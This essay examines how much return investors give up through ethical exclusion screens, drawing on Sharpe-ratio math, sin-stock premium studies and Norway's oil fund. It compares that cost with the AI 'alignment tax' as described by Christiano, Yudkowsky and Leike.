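# What exclusion-screened investing reveals about the performance cost of ethical constraints on optimizers

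## How forbidding options costs an optimizer, and what the alignment tax is

Exclusion-screened investing uses rules, called exclusion screens, that forbid holding certain assets on ethical grounds, whatever return the investor expects from them. Religious organizations, universities, unions, insurers and state governments invest this way. Geczy, Stambaugh and Levin (2003), in *Investing in Socially Responsible Mutual Funds*, sorted the screens into twenty categories, with tobacco the most popular target. They also cited an industry estimate that socially responsible investment in the United States came to $2.34 trillion in 2001, roughly 12 percent of professionally managed assets. Because the forbidden companies trade on public markets, economists can measure how much return investors give up by excluding them.

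Developers of AI systems face a broadly similar tradeoff. A system that has to behave acceptably may do less, cost more or arrive later than one without that requirement, and researchers call the difference the alignment tax. The investing record may offer hints about AI because it covers decades, while the AI record covers only a few years, but whether findings about portfolios apply to AI still has to be tested.

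An optimizer is anything that picks the best option it can find by some score, such as a portfolio manager or an AI agent. The options open to it are its opportunity set. Removing options from this set cannot raise the best score the optimizer can expect to reach, because every remaining option was already available. If its top choice is still allowed, nothing changes. Otherwise, it must take the best remaining option, which may score almost as well or much worse. Actual results can still improve. A ban on a stock that later collapses can leave an investor richer, and an optimizer with bad forecasts can gain from losing options it would have misjudged.

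### Portfolios, Sharpe ratios and alpha

An investor chooses a portfolio by deciding what share of the money to put into each asset. In the standard theory, two numbers describe the result: the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a Treasury bill pays) and the volatility, or standard deviation, of that return. The Sharpe ratio is the first number divided by the second. A portfolio that earns 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate with 15 percent volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40.

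Investors care about the Sharpe ratio because they can choose their level of risk separately. Moving half the money into Treasury bills halves both the excess return and the volatility, and borrowing to invest more raises both in proportion. An investor who holds the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio can therefore get the best return available at any level of risk. Kamstra and Shi (2021), in *Testing and Ranking of Asset Pricing Models Using the GRS Statistic*, write the problem as minimizing the variance ω′Ωω while holding the average excess return ω′μ at a target. Here ω lists the portfolio weights, μ the assets' average excess returns, and Ω their variances and covariances. The highest attainable squared Sharpe ratio is μ′Ω⁻¹μ, so an asset's value to the portfolio depends on both its own return and how it moves with the other assets.

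Excluding a sector with high returns therefore doesn't always hurt the investor. Suppose the permitted portfolio earns 6 percent above the risk-free rate, and the excluded sector tends to move 1.5 percent for every 1 percent move in that portfolio. An investor who borrows half the value of their capital and puts everything in the permitted portfolio expects to earn 9 percent above the risk-free rate. If the sector also averages 9 percent, it adds no return the investor couldn't already get, and it has fluctuations of its own. If it averages 11 percent, the permitted assets cannot reproduce 2 points of that return.

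Those 2 points are the sector's alpha, the part of an asset's average return that its exposure to stated benchmarks does not explain. Researchers estimate it by regressing the asset's excess returns on those of the benchmarks. The intercept is the alpha, and the residual is the month-to-month variation that the regression leaves unexplained. The benchmarks are often factors, which are traits such as small size or high profitability that many stocks share and that help explain their returns. A stock can have a large alpha against the market but none once the regression includes the right factors, so readers need to know the benchmarks to interpret an alpha.

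### What an exclusion costs

When the benchmarks are the permitted assets themselves, alpha gives the cost of an exclusion exactly. The result goes back to Gibbons, Ross and Shanken (1989), in *A Test of the Efficiency of a Given Portfolio*. Barillas, Kan and colleagues, in *Model Comparison with Sharpe Ratios*, state it in a form that translates directly to screens:

S²(full set) − S²(permitted set) = α′ Σ⁻¹ α

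Each S is the highest Sharpe ratio attainable from the corresponding set, α is the vector of the excluded assets' alphas against the permitted ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the excluded assets' residuals. If only one asset is excluded, the right-hand side equals (alpha ÷ residual volatility)². If several are excluded and their residuals are uncorrelated, it is the sum of these terms.

If the excluded assets all have zero alpha, excluding them causes no loss, and finance researchers say that the permitted assets "price" the excluded ones. Otherwise, the loss grows roughly with the square of alpha. If an asset's alpha doubled, an unrestricted investor would hold about twice as much of it and earn twice the extra return on each dollar held.

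If a permitted portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and an excluded sector has a residual volatility of 10 percent, a sector alpha of 2 percent would add (0.02 ÷ 0.10)² = 0.04 to the squared ratio of 0.16. The Sharpe ratio would rise to the square root of 0.20, or about 0.447. An alpha of 0.25 percent would add only 0.000625 to the squared ratio, raising the Sharpe ratio to about 0.401.

| Alpha of the excluded sector | Added to the squared Sharpe ratio | Best Sharpe ratio of the full set | Excess return at 15% volatility |
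|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.400 | 6.00% |
| 0.25% | 0.000625 | 0.401 | 6.01% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.412 | 6.18% |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.447 | 6.71% |
| 4% | 0.16 | 0.566 | 8.49% |

At an alpha of 0.25 percent, no fund would notice the cost, but at 2 percent a pension board would have to explain it. Residual volatility matters as much. If it were 20 percent instead of 10, the 2 percent alpha would raise the ratio only to 0.412, because the investor would have to take more unrewarded risk to earn that alpha.

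Geczy and colleagues express the loss in money. They score a portfolio by its average excess return minus a penalty for risk, E − ½Aσ², with A set at 2.75. The cost of an ethical constraint is the difference in score between the best unrestricted portfolio and the best permitted one. If the investor can borrow and lend freely, the best score is S² ÷ 2A, where S is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, so the cost is proportional to the difference in squared Sharpe ratios. In the example above, giving up the 2 percent alpha costs the investor the equivalent of a certain 0.73 percent a year, and giving up the 0.25 percent alpha costs about 0.01 percent.

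Their own data were the returns of American mutual funds through 2001. Restriction to socially responsible funds cost a few basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month for an investor who believed that exposure to the overall market explains expected returns and that no manager can pick stocks. Such an investor wants an index fund, and a mix of the screened funds tracked the index closely. The same restriction cost at least 30 basis points a month for an investor who was equally doubtful about managers but believed that small-company stocks and cheap stocks earn more, because few screened funds offered those exposures. The costs differed under identical screens because the two investors had different beliefs about what the missing funds would have earned. Part of the 30 basis points also reflects which funds were available in 2001, and an investor who bought individual stocks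 might have avoided that part.

The formula squares alpha, so excluding an asset with negative alpha also counts as a loss. This assumes the unrestricted investor could sell the asset short, meaning borrow it, sell it and profit when it lags. A fund that never sells short loses nothing when a screen removes an asset it would not have bought.

The formula also assumes that the true averages and covariances are known, but investors have only estimates. In any finite sample, the estimated alphas differ from zero by chance, so the full set of assets looks better than it is. Gibbons and colleagues built their test to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Kamstra and Shi found that popular R and Stata packages compute this test with a formula that rejects the null hypothesis too often when there are several benchmark portfolios, which would make excluded assets look valuable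 when they are not. Even so, *Sustainable Investment* (2026) derives that requiring a given ethical score also lowers the Sharpe ratio on new data, for large portfolios built on estimated covariances.

### Screening is not the same as forecasting

Many funds that describe themselves as responsible use ESG ratings, which are vendors' scores of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, to predict returns. A poor safety record may predict lawsuits, for example, and good governance may predict profits. Unlike exclusion, this practice, called ESG integration, takes nothing out of the opportunity set. The fund will buy a badly rated company if the price is low enough.

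Pedersen, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski (2021), in *Responsible investing*, put both uses into one model. Their "ESG-efficient frontier" is a curve showing the highest attainable Sharpe ratio for each average ESG score a portfolio might have. In a summary for PRI, a United Nations-backed network of investors, they measure the benefit of ESG information by how much it raises the curve's peak. The cost of ESG preferences is the Sharpe ratio an investor gives up by moving from the peak to a portfolio with a better ESG score.

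A screened fund can have fewer options and better information at the same time, and its returns show only the net effect. If it beats an unscreened fund, that does not contradict the argument about removed options, because its better information may have outweighed the loss. A fair comparison gives two investors the same forecasts and forbids one of them to act on some of those forecasts. Much of the disagreement over whether ethical investing pays comes from comparisons that do not hold forecasts equal.

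### The alignment tax

The computer scientist Paul Christiano brought the term *alignment tax* into use in a 2019 talk at EA Global San Francisco, an effective altruism conference. Wiktionary's entry for the term lists the talk as the first attested use and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. In this usage, an aligned system is one that tries to do what people want of it. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguishes alignment from competence, which he expects to improve with time whether or not alignment does. When the two conflict, he describes the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

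Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), that an aligned artificial general intelligence would take longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot always take the fastest route. He compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and computers, and expected the careful one to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever was less.

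The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. For cases in between, the entry follows Christiano in describing two ways to cope, which are getting companies and governments to accept the tax and doing research that lowers it.

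An alignment tax can be lost capability, extra expense or delay. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divided the competitiveness of an AI system into performance, cost and date. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax in a similar way. A performance tax is a drop in ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that this was 5 to 20 percent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and closer to three by the time he wrote.

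Leike also proposed a way to turn lost performance into extra compute: ask how much more computation the aligned model needs to get back to the baseline's score. If it has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, average compute is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's post has 40 percent, which counts the first attempt as extra.)

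How large an alignment tax is tolerable depends on who bears it. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival. But if AI systems did alignment research at a cost equal to 1 percent of a new model's budget, a 1,000 percent tax on that work would raise its cost to only 11 percent of the budget.

Technical work often uses "alignment tax" more narrowly, for lost performance alone. Leike wrote that researchers have usually measured this loss as the drop in a model's scores on standard benchmarks after alignment training. Such training sometimes raises the scores, making the tax negative. This is consistent with the rule that removing options never helps, because training changes the optimizer as well as its options. Before training, the model was not making the best use of what it had learned, much as an investor without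 ESG data was not at the peak of the frontier. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly warns against assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable, and recommends measuring safety and task performance together.

Stock exclusions are mainly relevant to the first of these burdens, lost capability. An AI agent barred from deceiving a customer resembles a fund barred from tobacco, since both have a score to maximize and moves they may not make. The reasoning behind the portfolio formula may carry over to the agent, so that a prohibition lowers the best achievable score only to the extent that the permitted options can't reproduce what the forbidden ones offer. The exact formula does not carry over, because it depends on averages, covariances and the freedom to scale a portfolio up or down.

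### What the cases have to settle

For investors, the size of the cost in practice depends on whether excluded companies have alpha. One theory predicts that they do, because if enough people refuse to hold a stock, its price falls and those who still hold it earn more. Economists call that extra return the sin premium.

The cost of forbidding options could shrink as the opportunity set grows, because there are more substitutes, or it could grow as the optimizer improves, because a better optimizer finds more to do with each option. Finance measures an optimizer's skill by the correlation between its forecasts and actual outcomes (the information coefficient), and its opportunities by breadth, the number of independent bets it can make.

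Funds routinely report tracking error, the volatility of the difference between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's. This does not measure the cost of screening, because a screened fund can have a large tracking error and lose nothing if its returns are above the benchmark as often as below it.

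## Sin stocks: whether excluded companies earn higher returns

American tobacco stocks returned 14.6 percent a year over 115 years, while the American market as a whole returned 9.6 percent, according to Credit Suisse figures in The Irish Times' *The wages of 'sin' are higher returns*. A dollar invested in tobacco grew to $6.2 million, compared with $38,255 in the market. Economists call shares in companies like these sin stocks, and one explanation for their returns is a sin premium created by investors who refuse to buy them. The tobacco record is weak evidence for this premium because few people considered tobacco sinful before the mid-1960s, as Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) point out in *The price of sin*, so a boycott cannot explain the returns of the earlier decades.

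### How a boycott could raise returns

Every share must have an owner, so if pension funds and churches refuse to hold brewers' shares, other investors must own more of them than they would otherwise choose. Anything that hurts brewers in particular, such as a new tax, then hurts these investors more, and they will accept that risk only at a lower price. The brewers' expected profits have not changed, so a buyer who pays less for the shares can expect a higher return.

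Robert Merton set out this logic in a 1987 model of stocks that many investors neglect. In standard theory, investors spread their money so widely that risks peculiar to one company hardly matter to them, and only the company's exposure to the overall market affects its expected return. When a stock has few owners, they cannot spread its risk widely enough for this to hold. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) applied the idea to polluting companies. In its model, green investors avoid polluters, so fewer people share the polluters' risk. This lowers the polluters' share prices and makes it more expensive for them to raise capital.

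The size of the premium depends on how much wealth abstains. Take investors who score portfolios as in the previous section, with a risk penalty set by A. Each of them wants to put a fraction α ÷ (A × σ²) of their wealth into the sector, where α is its alpha against the permitted assets and σ its residual volatility. If the sector makes up a fraction w of the market, and investors with a fraction q of all wealth refuse to hold it, the others must hold w ÷ (1 − q) each. The price adjusts until the two amounts are equal, which gives

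α = A × σ² × w ÷ (1 − q)

The table uses A = 3, a residual volatility of 10 percent, and a sector that makes up 5 percent of the market.

| Share of wealth that abstains | Sector's share of the other investors' portfolios | Alpha of the sector | Part due to the boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.15% | 0 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
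| 75% | 20% | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.50% | 1.35% |

The sector has a small alpha even if nobody abstains, because the benchmark leaves the sector out and investors want some reward for bearing its own fluctuations. A boycott by half of all wealth adds only 0.15 percentage points a year to this alpha, and the effect becomes large only when nearly everyone abstains. A boycott by 12 percent of wealth, roughly the share of American managed assets that was screened in 2001, adds about 0.02 points. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) cites similar evidence from Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), who found that responsible funds raise companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions much.

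The theory also implies that owners lose money while a boycott is spreading, since the price has to fall before the higher return can begin. This may have happened with tobacco. Hong and Kacperczyk found that tobacco stocks lagged the market by about 3 percent a year between 1947, when alarming health reports began to appear, and 1965, when Congress required warnings on cigarette packs. They caution that the companies' business prospects were also changing.

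### The evidence for a premium

Hong and Kacperczyk's study is the best-known test. It covers 193 American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies between 1926 and 2006, only 56 of which were still trading in 2006. It compares them with companies in food, soft drinks, entertainment, and restaurants and hotels, because other industry classifications often group beer with soda and tobacco with food.

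Hong and Kacperczyk's main test covers 1965 to 2006. They took the monthly return of a portfolio with equal amounts in each sin stock, subtracted the return of a similar portfolio of comparison stocks, and regressed the difference on four factors: the overall market, company size, value (how cheap a stock is relative to the company's book value) and momentum (how well it has done in the past year). The alpha, the part of the difference these factors don't explain, was 26 basis points a month, or about 3.1 percent a year. A second test compared individual stocks, controlling for size, valuation, recent returns and other traits, and found 29 basis points. The figure fell to 21 without tobacco companies, whose lawsuits may have ended better than investors had feared. It was also 21 in a sample of Canadian and European stocks from 1985 to 2006, with borderline statistical significance.

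Sin stocks were also about 15 to 20 percent cheaper relative to book value or earnings. Hong and Kacperczyk estimated the expected return this implies using a standard formula, in which price is proportional to 1 ÷ (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of profits. With r at 12 percent and g at 4 percent, a price 17 percent lower implies about 1.6 points of extra return, which they round to 2. This check is useful because lucky court verdicts can inflate past returns more easily than they can lower prices.

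To connect the returns with a boycott, "The Price of Sin" examines who owned the shares. Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23 percent of the average sin stock and 28 percent of a comparable one. Banks, insurers, pension plans and universities, which face public scrutiny, accounted for most of the shortfall. For mutual funds and investment advisers, a group that includes hedge funds, the difference was not statistically significant. Sin stocks also had fewer analysts following them, an average of 1.3 each, compared with 1.7 for comparable companies.

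A boycott would produce this pattern of ownership, but the boycott looks too small to explain the premium. The gap in institutional ownership is only 5 percentage points, whereas in the table above an alpha of 3 percent requires nearly all investors to abstain. Hong and Kacperczyk argued that a milder boycott could be enough, using a simplified version of Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model. They assumed that the abstainers are large institutions with more than three times the risk tolerance of other investors, which makes their absence matter more, and that sin companies' cash flows are twice as volatile as other companies'.

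With 15 percent of investors abstaining, the model gives an expected return of 9.6 percent on sin stocks and 7.6 percent on other stocks, a gap close to the one in the data. But if those investors stopped abstaining, sin stocks would still return 8.8 percent, because the model makes them riskier for everybody. The boycott itself adds only about 0.7 points. The model produces even that effect only if the sin sector as a whole has an annual volatility of more than 60 percent, whereas the sin portfolio in the paper's data had about 19 percent.

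The estimate is also imprecise. The alpha of 26 basis points a month has a standard error of 13, so even with 42 years of data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 6 percent a year. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. When Hong and Kacperczyk left out their control for related industries, the premium fell to between 15 and 21 basis points and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the premium may therefore come from poor returns on food, entertainment and hotel stocks. An investor who sells sin stocks and buys the rest of the market does not give up that part.

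Other studies used wider definitions of sin and found premiums of similar size or larger. *Sin Stock Returns* (Fabozzi, Ma and Oliphant, 2008) covered 21 countries over 1970–2007 and included any company that earned more than 30 percent of its revenue from alcohol, tobacco, weapons, biotechnology, gambling or adult services. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) reports that these stocks beat the market by more than 3 percent a year before any adjustment for risk and by almost 6 percent after adjusting for market exposure alone.

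Trinks and Scholtens (2017), in *The Opportunity Cost of Negative Screening in Socially Responsible Investing*, identified controversial companies individually instead of excluding whole industries. They used industry codes and keyword searches, then checked each company by hand. They found 1,634 stocks from 94 countries over 1991–2012, involved in any of 14 controversial issues that ranged from tobacco and gambling to fur, pork and stem cells. They adjusted returns for the same four factors as Hong and Kacperczyk and estimated median regressions, which are less sensitive to extreme months than ordinary regressions. A summary from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, gives the alpha of screened portfolios as –0.25 percent. The controversial stocks did less well when Trinks and Scholtens weighted all companies equally.

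The results by issue fit the boycott theory poorly. *Costs Of Socially Responsible Investing* (Swedroe, 2016) lists alcohol, tobacco, animal testing, contraceptives, fur and genetic engineering as the issues with clearly positive abnormal returns. Only the first two are among the usual reasons for exclusion. Adult entertainment, which many funds do exclude, did slightly worse than the market. A company that makes contraceptives or tests on animals is often a drug company, and drug companies can have high returns for reasons unrelated to investors' ethical objections.

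### Profitable companies under another name

Blitz and Fabozzi proposed such a reason, nine years after Fabozzi reported the 6 percent premium. In 2015, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French had added two factors to their standard model of stock returns. The profitability factor is the return on highly profitable companies minus the return on unprofitable ones. The investment factor is the return on companies that expand their assets slowly minus the return on those that expand fast. Both factors had positive average returns, and a typical tobacco company is very profitable and builds few new factories.

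Blitz and Fabozzi built a portfolio of alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons stocks, weighted by market value. Their longest American sample, from July 1963 to December 2016, leaves out gambling for lack of data. Against the market alone, sin stocks had an alpha of 0.47 percent a month, larger than Hong and Kacperczyk's. The alpha remained significant after they controlled for size, value and momentum. It shrank but remained significant when they added a factor for the high risk-adjusted returns of stocks with low market exposure. When they replaced that factor with profitability and investment factors, the alpha was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

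The pattern was similar elsewhere over 1990–2016. In Europe the alpha turned negative once the regression included the two new factors, and for developed markets as a whole it was slightly below zero. Japanese sin stocks had no significant alpha even without those factors. No single industry kept a significant alpha in any region.

Other researchers have reached the same result. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes work by Greg Richey, who found that American vice stocks had an alpha of 2.5 to 2.9 percent a year under the older models and 0.1 percent with the two new factors. The Evidence-Based Investor (2024) summarizes work by Sagbakken and Zhang, who found no clear premium for traditional sin stocks or for industries that investors have only recently begun to exclude.

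If a cigarette maker's stock earns higher returns because the company is profitable and expands slowly, a fund that excludes it can buy permitted companies with the same traits and expect the same reward. In the terms of the previous section, the permitted assets then price the excluded ones, and the screen costs nothing. But Blitz and Fabozzi note that if the fund simply drops sin stocks without making this substitution, its expected return still falls, because the remaining portfolio contains fewer companies with these traits.

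A statistically insignificant alpha does not rule out a small premium. With a residual volatility of 10 percent, a researcher would need about 100 years of returns to detect an alpha of 2 percent a year at the usual level of significance. Detecting the 0.15 percent in the table, which results from a boycott by investors who hold half of all wealth, would take almost 18,000 years. The regressions are therefore weak evidence for or against the modest premium that the theory predicts.

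### Whether the new factors hide a boycott

Defenders of the premium can answer that a boycott affects more than the boycotted stocks. In *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, Luo and Balvers (2017) argue that the investors who still hold those stocks own so much of them that they want extra return from anything that tends to fall at the same time, including companies to which nobody objects. Luo and Balvers call this extra return a boycott risk premium and found that it was higher when socially responsible investors held a larger share of wealth.

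*A Sustainable Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Zerbib, 2022) models a market in which some investors exclude certain stocks and others prefer greener ones. The premium on an excluded stock depends on its own risk and on how it moves with the other excluded stocks. A boycott would therefore have little effect on the premium unless it covered a group of stocks that rise and fall together. Zerbib estimated a positive average premium for American sin stocks.

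If permitted companies share the boycott premium, a regression that controls for other factors could hide it. Controlling for the investment factor could also remove part of the boycott's effect on returns, because a boycott that raises a company's cost of capital should lead it to expand more slowly, and the slow expansion being controlled for may therefore be a result of the boycott.

When Blitz and Fabozzi reversed the test, a sin-stock factor could not explain the returns on the profitability and investment factors. This is some evidence against the idea that a boycott of sin stocks causes those returns. Both factors draw on companies across the whole market, and sin stocks were only about 2.5 percent of it by value, so it would be surprising if boycotting them were responsible for the high returns of profitable companies in general.

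The cause of any extra return on sin stocks matters to anyone who hopes a boycott will punish companies, but it matters less for measuring what the screen costs. An investor who can get the same return from permitted stocks loses nothing by excluding sin stocks, whether their extra return came from a boycott or from good management.

Studies also disagree because they weight companies differently. Hong and Kacperczyk gave a small brewer as much weight as Philip Morris, and Adamsson and Hoepner (2015) attributed their premium to this bias toward small companies, according to Alpha Architect's *Daily Academic Alpha Sin Stock Premiums* (2016). Højgaard's master's thesis, *Do Sin Stocks Outperform the Market* (2025), is consistent with this. It covers European alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks from 2005 to 2024, and found a positive alpha with equal weights and a weaker one with weights by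 market value. It also found a decline after 2016, which is hard to reconcile with the boycott theory because ethical investing was growing at the time. Trinks and Scholtens found that equal weighting had the opposite effect in their broader sample, so small companies cannot be the whole explanation.

### Weapons makers since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defence stocks, which some investors exclude, very profitable to own. The MSCI Aerospace & Defence index rose 49.25 percent in the year to November 28, 2025, according to *Europe rearms, defence returns surge, asset owners rethink exposure* (2025). A Morningstar analyst told IPE, a magazine for pension investors, that defence stocks returned 320 percent over ten years, compared with 198 percent for global stocks, and that most of the defence return came after the invasion.

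These gains look more like the effect of news than a sin premium. A premium should reach shareholders gradually, as a slightly higher return in ordinary years. Within a month of the invasion, European arms makers had gained more than 20 percent beyond what their usual relation to the market predicted, according to an event study on the SAFE Finance Blog. Investors had learned that European governments would buy far more weapons, so they bid up the shares. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, arms makers had no significant abnormal return.

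Many ethical investors also changed their minds. Corporate Knights' *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has put weapons makers back in responsible investment* reports that UBS, Allianz and DWS dropped rules barring their sustainable funds from holding companies that earned more than 10 percent of their revenue from military production. When abstainers return, the theory predicts a single rise in price followed by lower returns. In the table, a fall in the abstaining share from 50 to 25 percent lowers the required return by 0.1 percentage points, which would raise the price by only a little over 1 percent under Hong and Kacperczyk's assumptions about growth and discounting. Re-entry on that scale cannot explain a gain of 49 percent in a year.

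It is also unclear how many investors were avoiding these stocks. Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics under European Union disclosure rules. About 92 percent of them exclude controversial weapons, which typically include cluster bombs and landmines, but only about 31 percent explicitly exclude military contractors, according to Morningstar research in Global Trading's *ESG 3% underperformance, $43.9bln outflows usher defence exclusion rethink*. Mitra (2026) reports in *Article 8 ETFs retain arms, fossil fuel exposure, research shows* that most Article 8 exchange-traded stock funds still own makers of conventional weapons. Sustainable funds held a record $4.24 trillion in mid-2026, according to Morgan Stanley's *Sustainable Funds Outperformed Traditional Peers in First Half 2026* (2026), but that total is therefore a poor measure of the size of any one boycott.

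*The Price of Permission* (2026) has the same problem with American data. It applies seven screening standards to stocks from 1999 to 2024 and records which companies each standard would allow. It notes that the number of standards a company fails does not show how much money was kept out of its stock, because nobody has a historical record of how much money was invested under each standard. Without that record, researchers cannot test directly whether the premium rises with the share of wealth held by investors who exclude the stock.

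### What the dispute means for the cost of a screen

Excluding sin stocks costs little for an investor who would otherwise hold the whole market, even if Hong and Kacperczyk are right. A fund that would otherwise keep 2.5 percent of its money in sin stocks, and gives up 3.1 percent a year on that money, loses about 0.08 percentage points a year. Over the ten years that IPE reports, defence stocks returned about 15.4 percent a year and global stocks 11.5 percent. If defence made up 2.5 percent of the index throughout, excluding it cost about 0.1 points a year, in a decade that was unusually bad for funds that exclude such stocks. If Blitz and Fabozzi are right, the expected risk-adjusted cost is close to zero for a fund that replaces the lost factor exposure.

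The disagreement matters more to an investor who would bet heavily on these industries. In the previous section, giving up a sector with an alpha of 2 percent cost the equivalent of a risk-free 0.73 percent a year, but that investor would otherwise have put about 73 percent of their wealth into the sector. If they could put in at most 5 percent, excluding the sector would cost about 0.10 percent a year.

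## Norway's oil fund and CalPERS: what two public funds lost by excluding companies

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, known as the oil fund, closely tracks the world's stock markets but excludes some companies on ethical grounds. These exclusions have lowered the return on its equity benchmark by 0.03 percentage points a year since 2006, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. CalPERS, the pension system for California's public employees, sold its tobacco shares around 2001. Relative to its stock holdings, that one exclusion seems to have cost CalPERS about four times as much a year as all of the oil fund's exclusions combined.

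### How Norway's fund excludes companies

Norway's oil fund invests the country's oil and gas wealth abroad. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026) and is worth more than €2 trillion (Euronews, *Norway may open €2 trillion wealth fund to nuclear weapons makers*, 2026). The Ministry of Finance chooses the fund's benchmark, which is close to a portfolio of all the world's shares, and limits how far the managers may depart from it.

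The fund made its first exclusion in 2002, when it sold its shares in Singapore Technologies, a maker of anti-personnel mines that human rights groups and politicians had criticized. A government committee then argued that owning part of a company can make an investor complicit in gross wrongs the company is likely to commit. In 2004 the government adopted ethical guidelines and set up a Council on Ethics to apply them. *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) describes the rules that followed.

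Product rules cover what a company makes or sells, including tobacco, cannabis, coal and certain weapons, such as nuclear arms and cluster munitions. Conduct rules cover how a company behaves, including human rights abuses, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. Under the conduct rules, the Council has to judge whether a company poses an unacceptable risk of further wrongdoing. A company that has stopped the offending activity can return to the fund.

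Until November 2025 the Council investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and the central bank's executive board made the decisions. For coal, the fund's own managers proposed the exclusions. They used a limit of 30 percent of a company's business and, from 2019, added absolute limits that also covered large companies with a smaller share of coal. By the end of 2025 the fund had excluded 65 companies under the coal rule, more than under any other rule, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

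The fund sold its shares in a company before the exclusion was announced. It then published the company's name and the reasons for excluding it, which few large investors do. Its best-known case is Wal-Mart, which it excluded in 2006 over child labour among suppliers, dangerous working conditions and the suppression of unions. The American ambassador complained to the finance ministry. The exclusion ended in 2019, after Wal-Mart had settled the lawsuits the Council had cited and begun auditing its suppliers.

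Berle and colleagues counted 189 companies that the fund excluded at some point between 2005 and 2021. The fund excluded 122 of them for their products (75 for coal, 26 for weapons and 21 for tobacco) and the other 67 for their conduct, most often environmental damage. It had readmitted 26 of the 189.

When the fund excludes a company, the finance ministry also removes it from the benchmark. This is fair to the managers, who did not choose the ethical rules, but it means that neither the usual comparison with the benchmark nor the tracking error includes the cost of exclusion. If an excluded company doubles in price, neither the fund nor the benchmark gains. The people of Norway still bear the cost. According to a review by the Norwegian government, about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the benchmark's return. To find the cost of exclusion, the managers have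 to compare the benchmark with a second index that still contains the excluded companies.

### The fund's own account

Norges Bank Investment Management published that comparison in February 2026. The last row of the table covers a separate practice, in which the managers sell the fund's shares in companies they expect to be bad investments.

| Decision | Effect on total return, percentage points | Effect per year |
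|---|---|---|
| Product exclusions, since 2006 | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Conduct exclusions, since 2006 | +1.10 | +0.01 |
| All ethical exclusions, since 2006 | −2.42 | −0.03 |
| Sales for financial reasons, since 2012 | +0.68 | +0.01 |

The total of 2.42 points is a percentage of the money invested in 2006, which makes the loss look larger than it is. The two figures for all exclusions imply that this money roughly quadrupled. An investor who loses 0.03 points a year for 20 years ends up with about 0.6 percent less. For a €2 trillion fund with 70 percent in shares, losing 0.03 points on those shares comes to about €420 million a year.

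Most of the loss came from excluding weapons makers, and some from excluding tobacco companies. Far more companies are excluded for coal than for weapons, but the managers do not list coal among the main causes. The number of excluded companies is therefore a poor guide to the cost, which depends on how much of the index they would have made up and how their returns compared with the rest.

Conduct exclusions raised returns, and the managers say that excluding companies for severe environmental damage helped most. One explanation is that investors underestimate the fines, lawsuits and lost permits that such companies are likely to face. If so, the Council's ethical investigations also turned up useful financial information. But there were only 67 cases, and a handful of companies that did badly for unrelated reasons could have produced the same gain.

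The sales for financial reasons give some idea of how much a fund can gain by deliberately looking for such companies. Since 2012 the managers have made 633 decisions to sell or avoid companies whose environmental, social or governance problems they considered a financial risk. These have added 0.01 points a year, about the same as the conduct exclusions. The decisions are forecasts, so they stay within the managers' tracking error limits and count toward the managers' results. The managers can reverse a decision when a company's outlook improves, and have done so 39 times.

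The fund's account compares returns without adjusting them for risk, so it does not give the loss in Sharpe ratio. It also compares indexes, which don't include the trading costs the fund pays when it excludes a company and has to sell a large holding. Its annual figure is an average that includes years when the fund had fewer exclusions than it has now, since the tobacco rule dates from 2010 and the coal exclusions from 2016.

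### What the excluded companies earned

Berle and colleagues instead measured the returns of the excluded companies. They built a portfolio, adding each company when the fund excluded it and removing it if the fund took it back. The portfolio's alpha was about 5 percent a year, and they found similar results with other pricing models and weightings.

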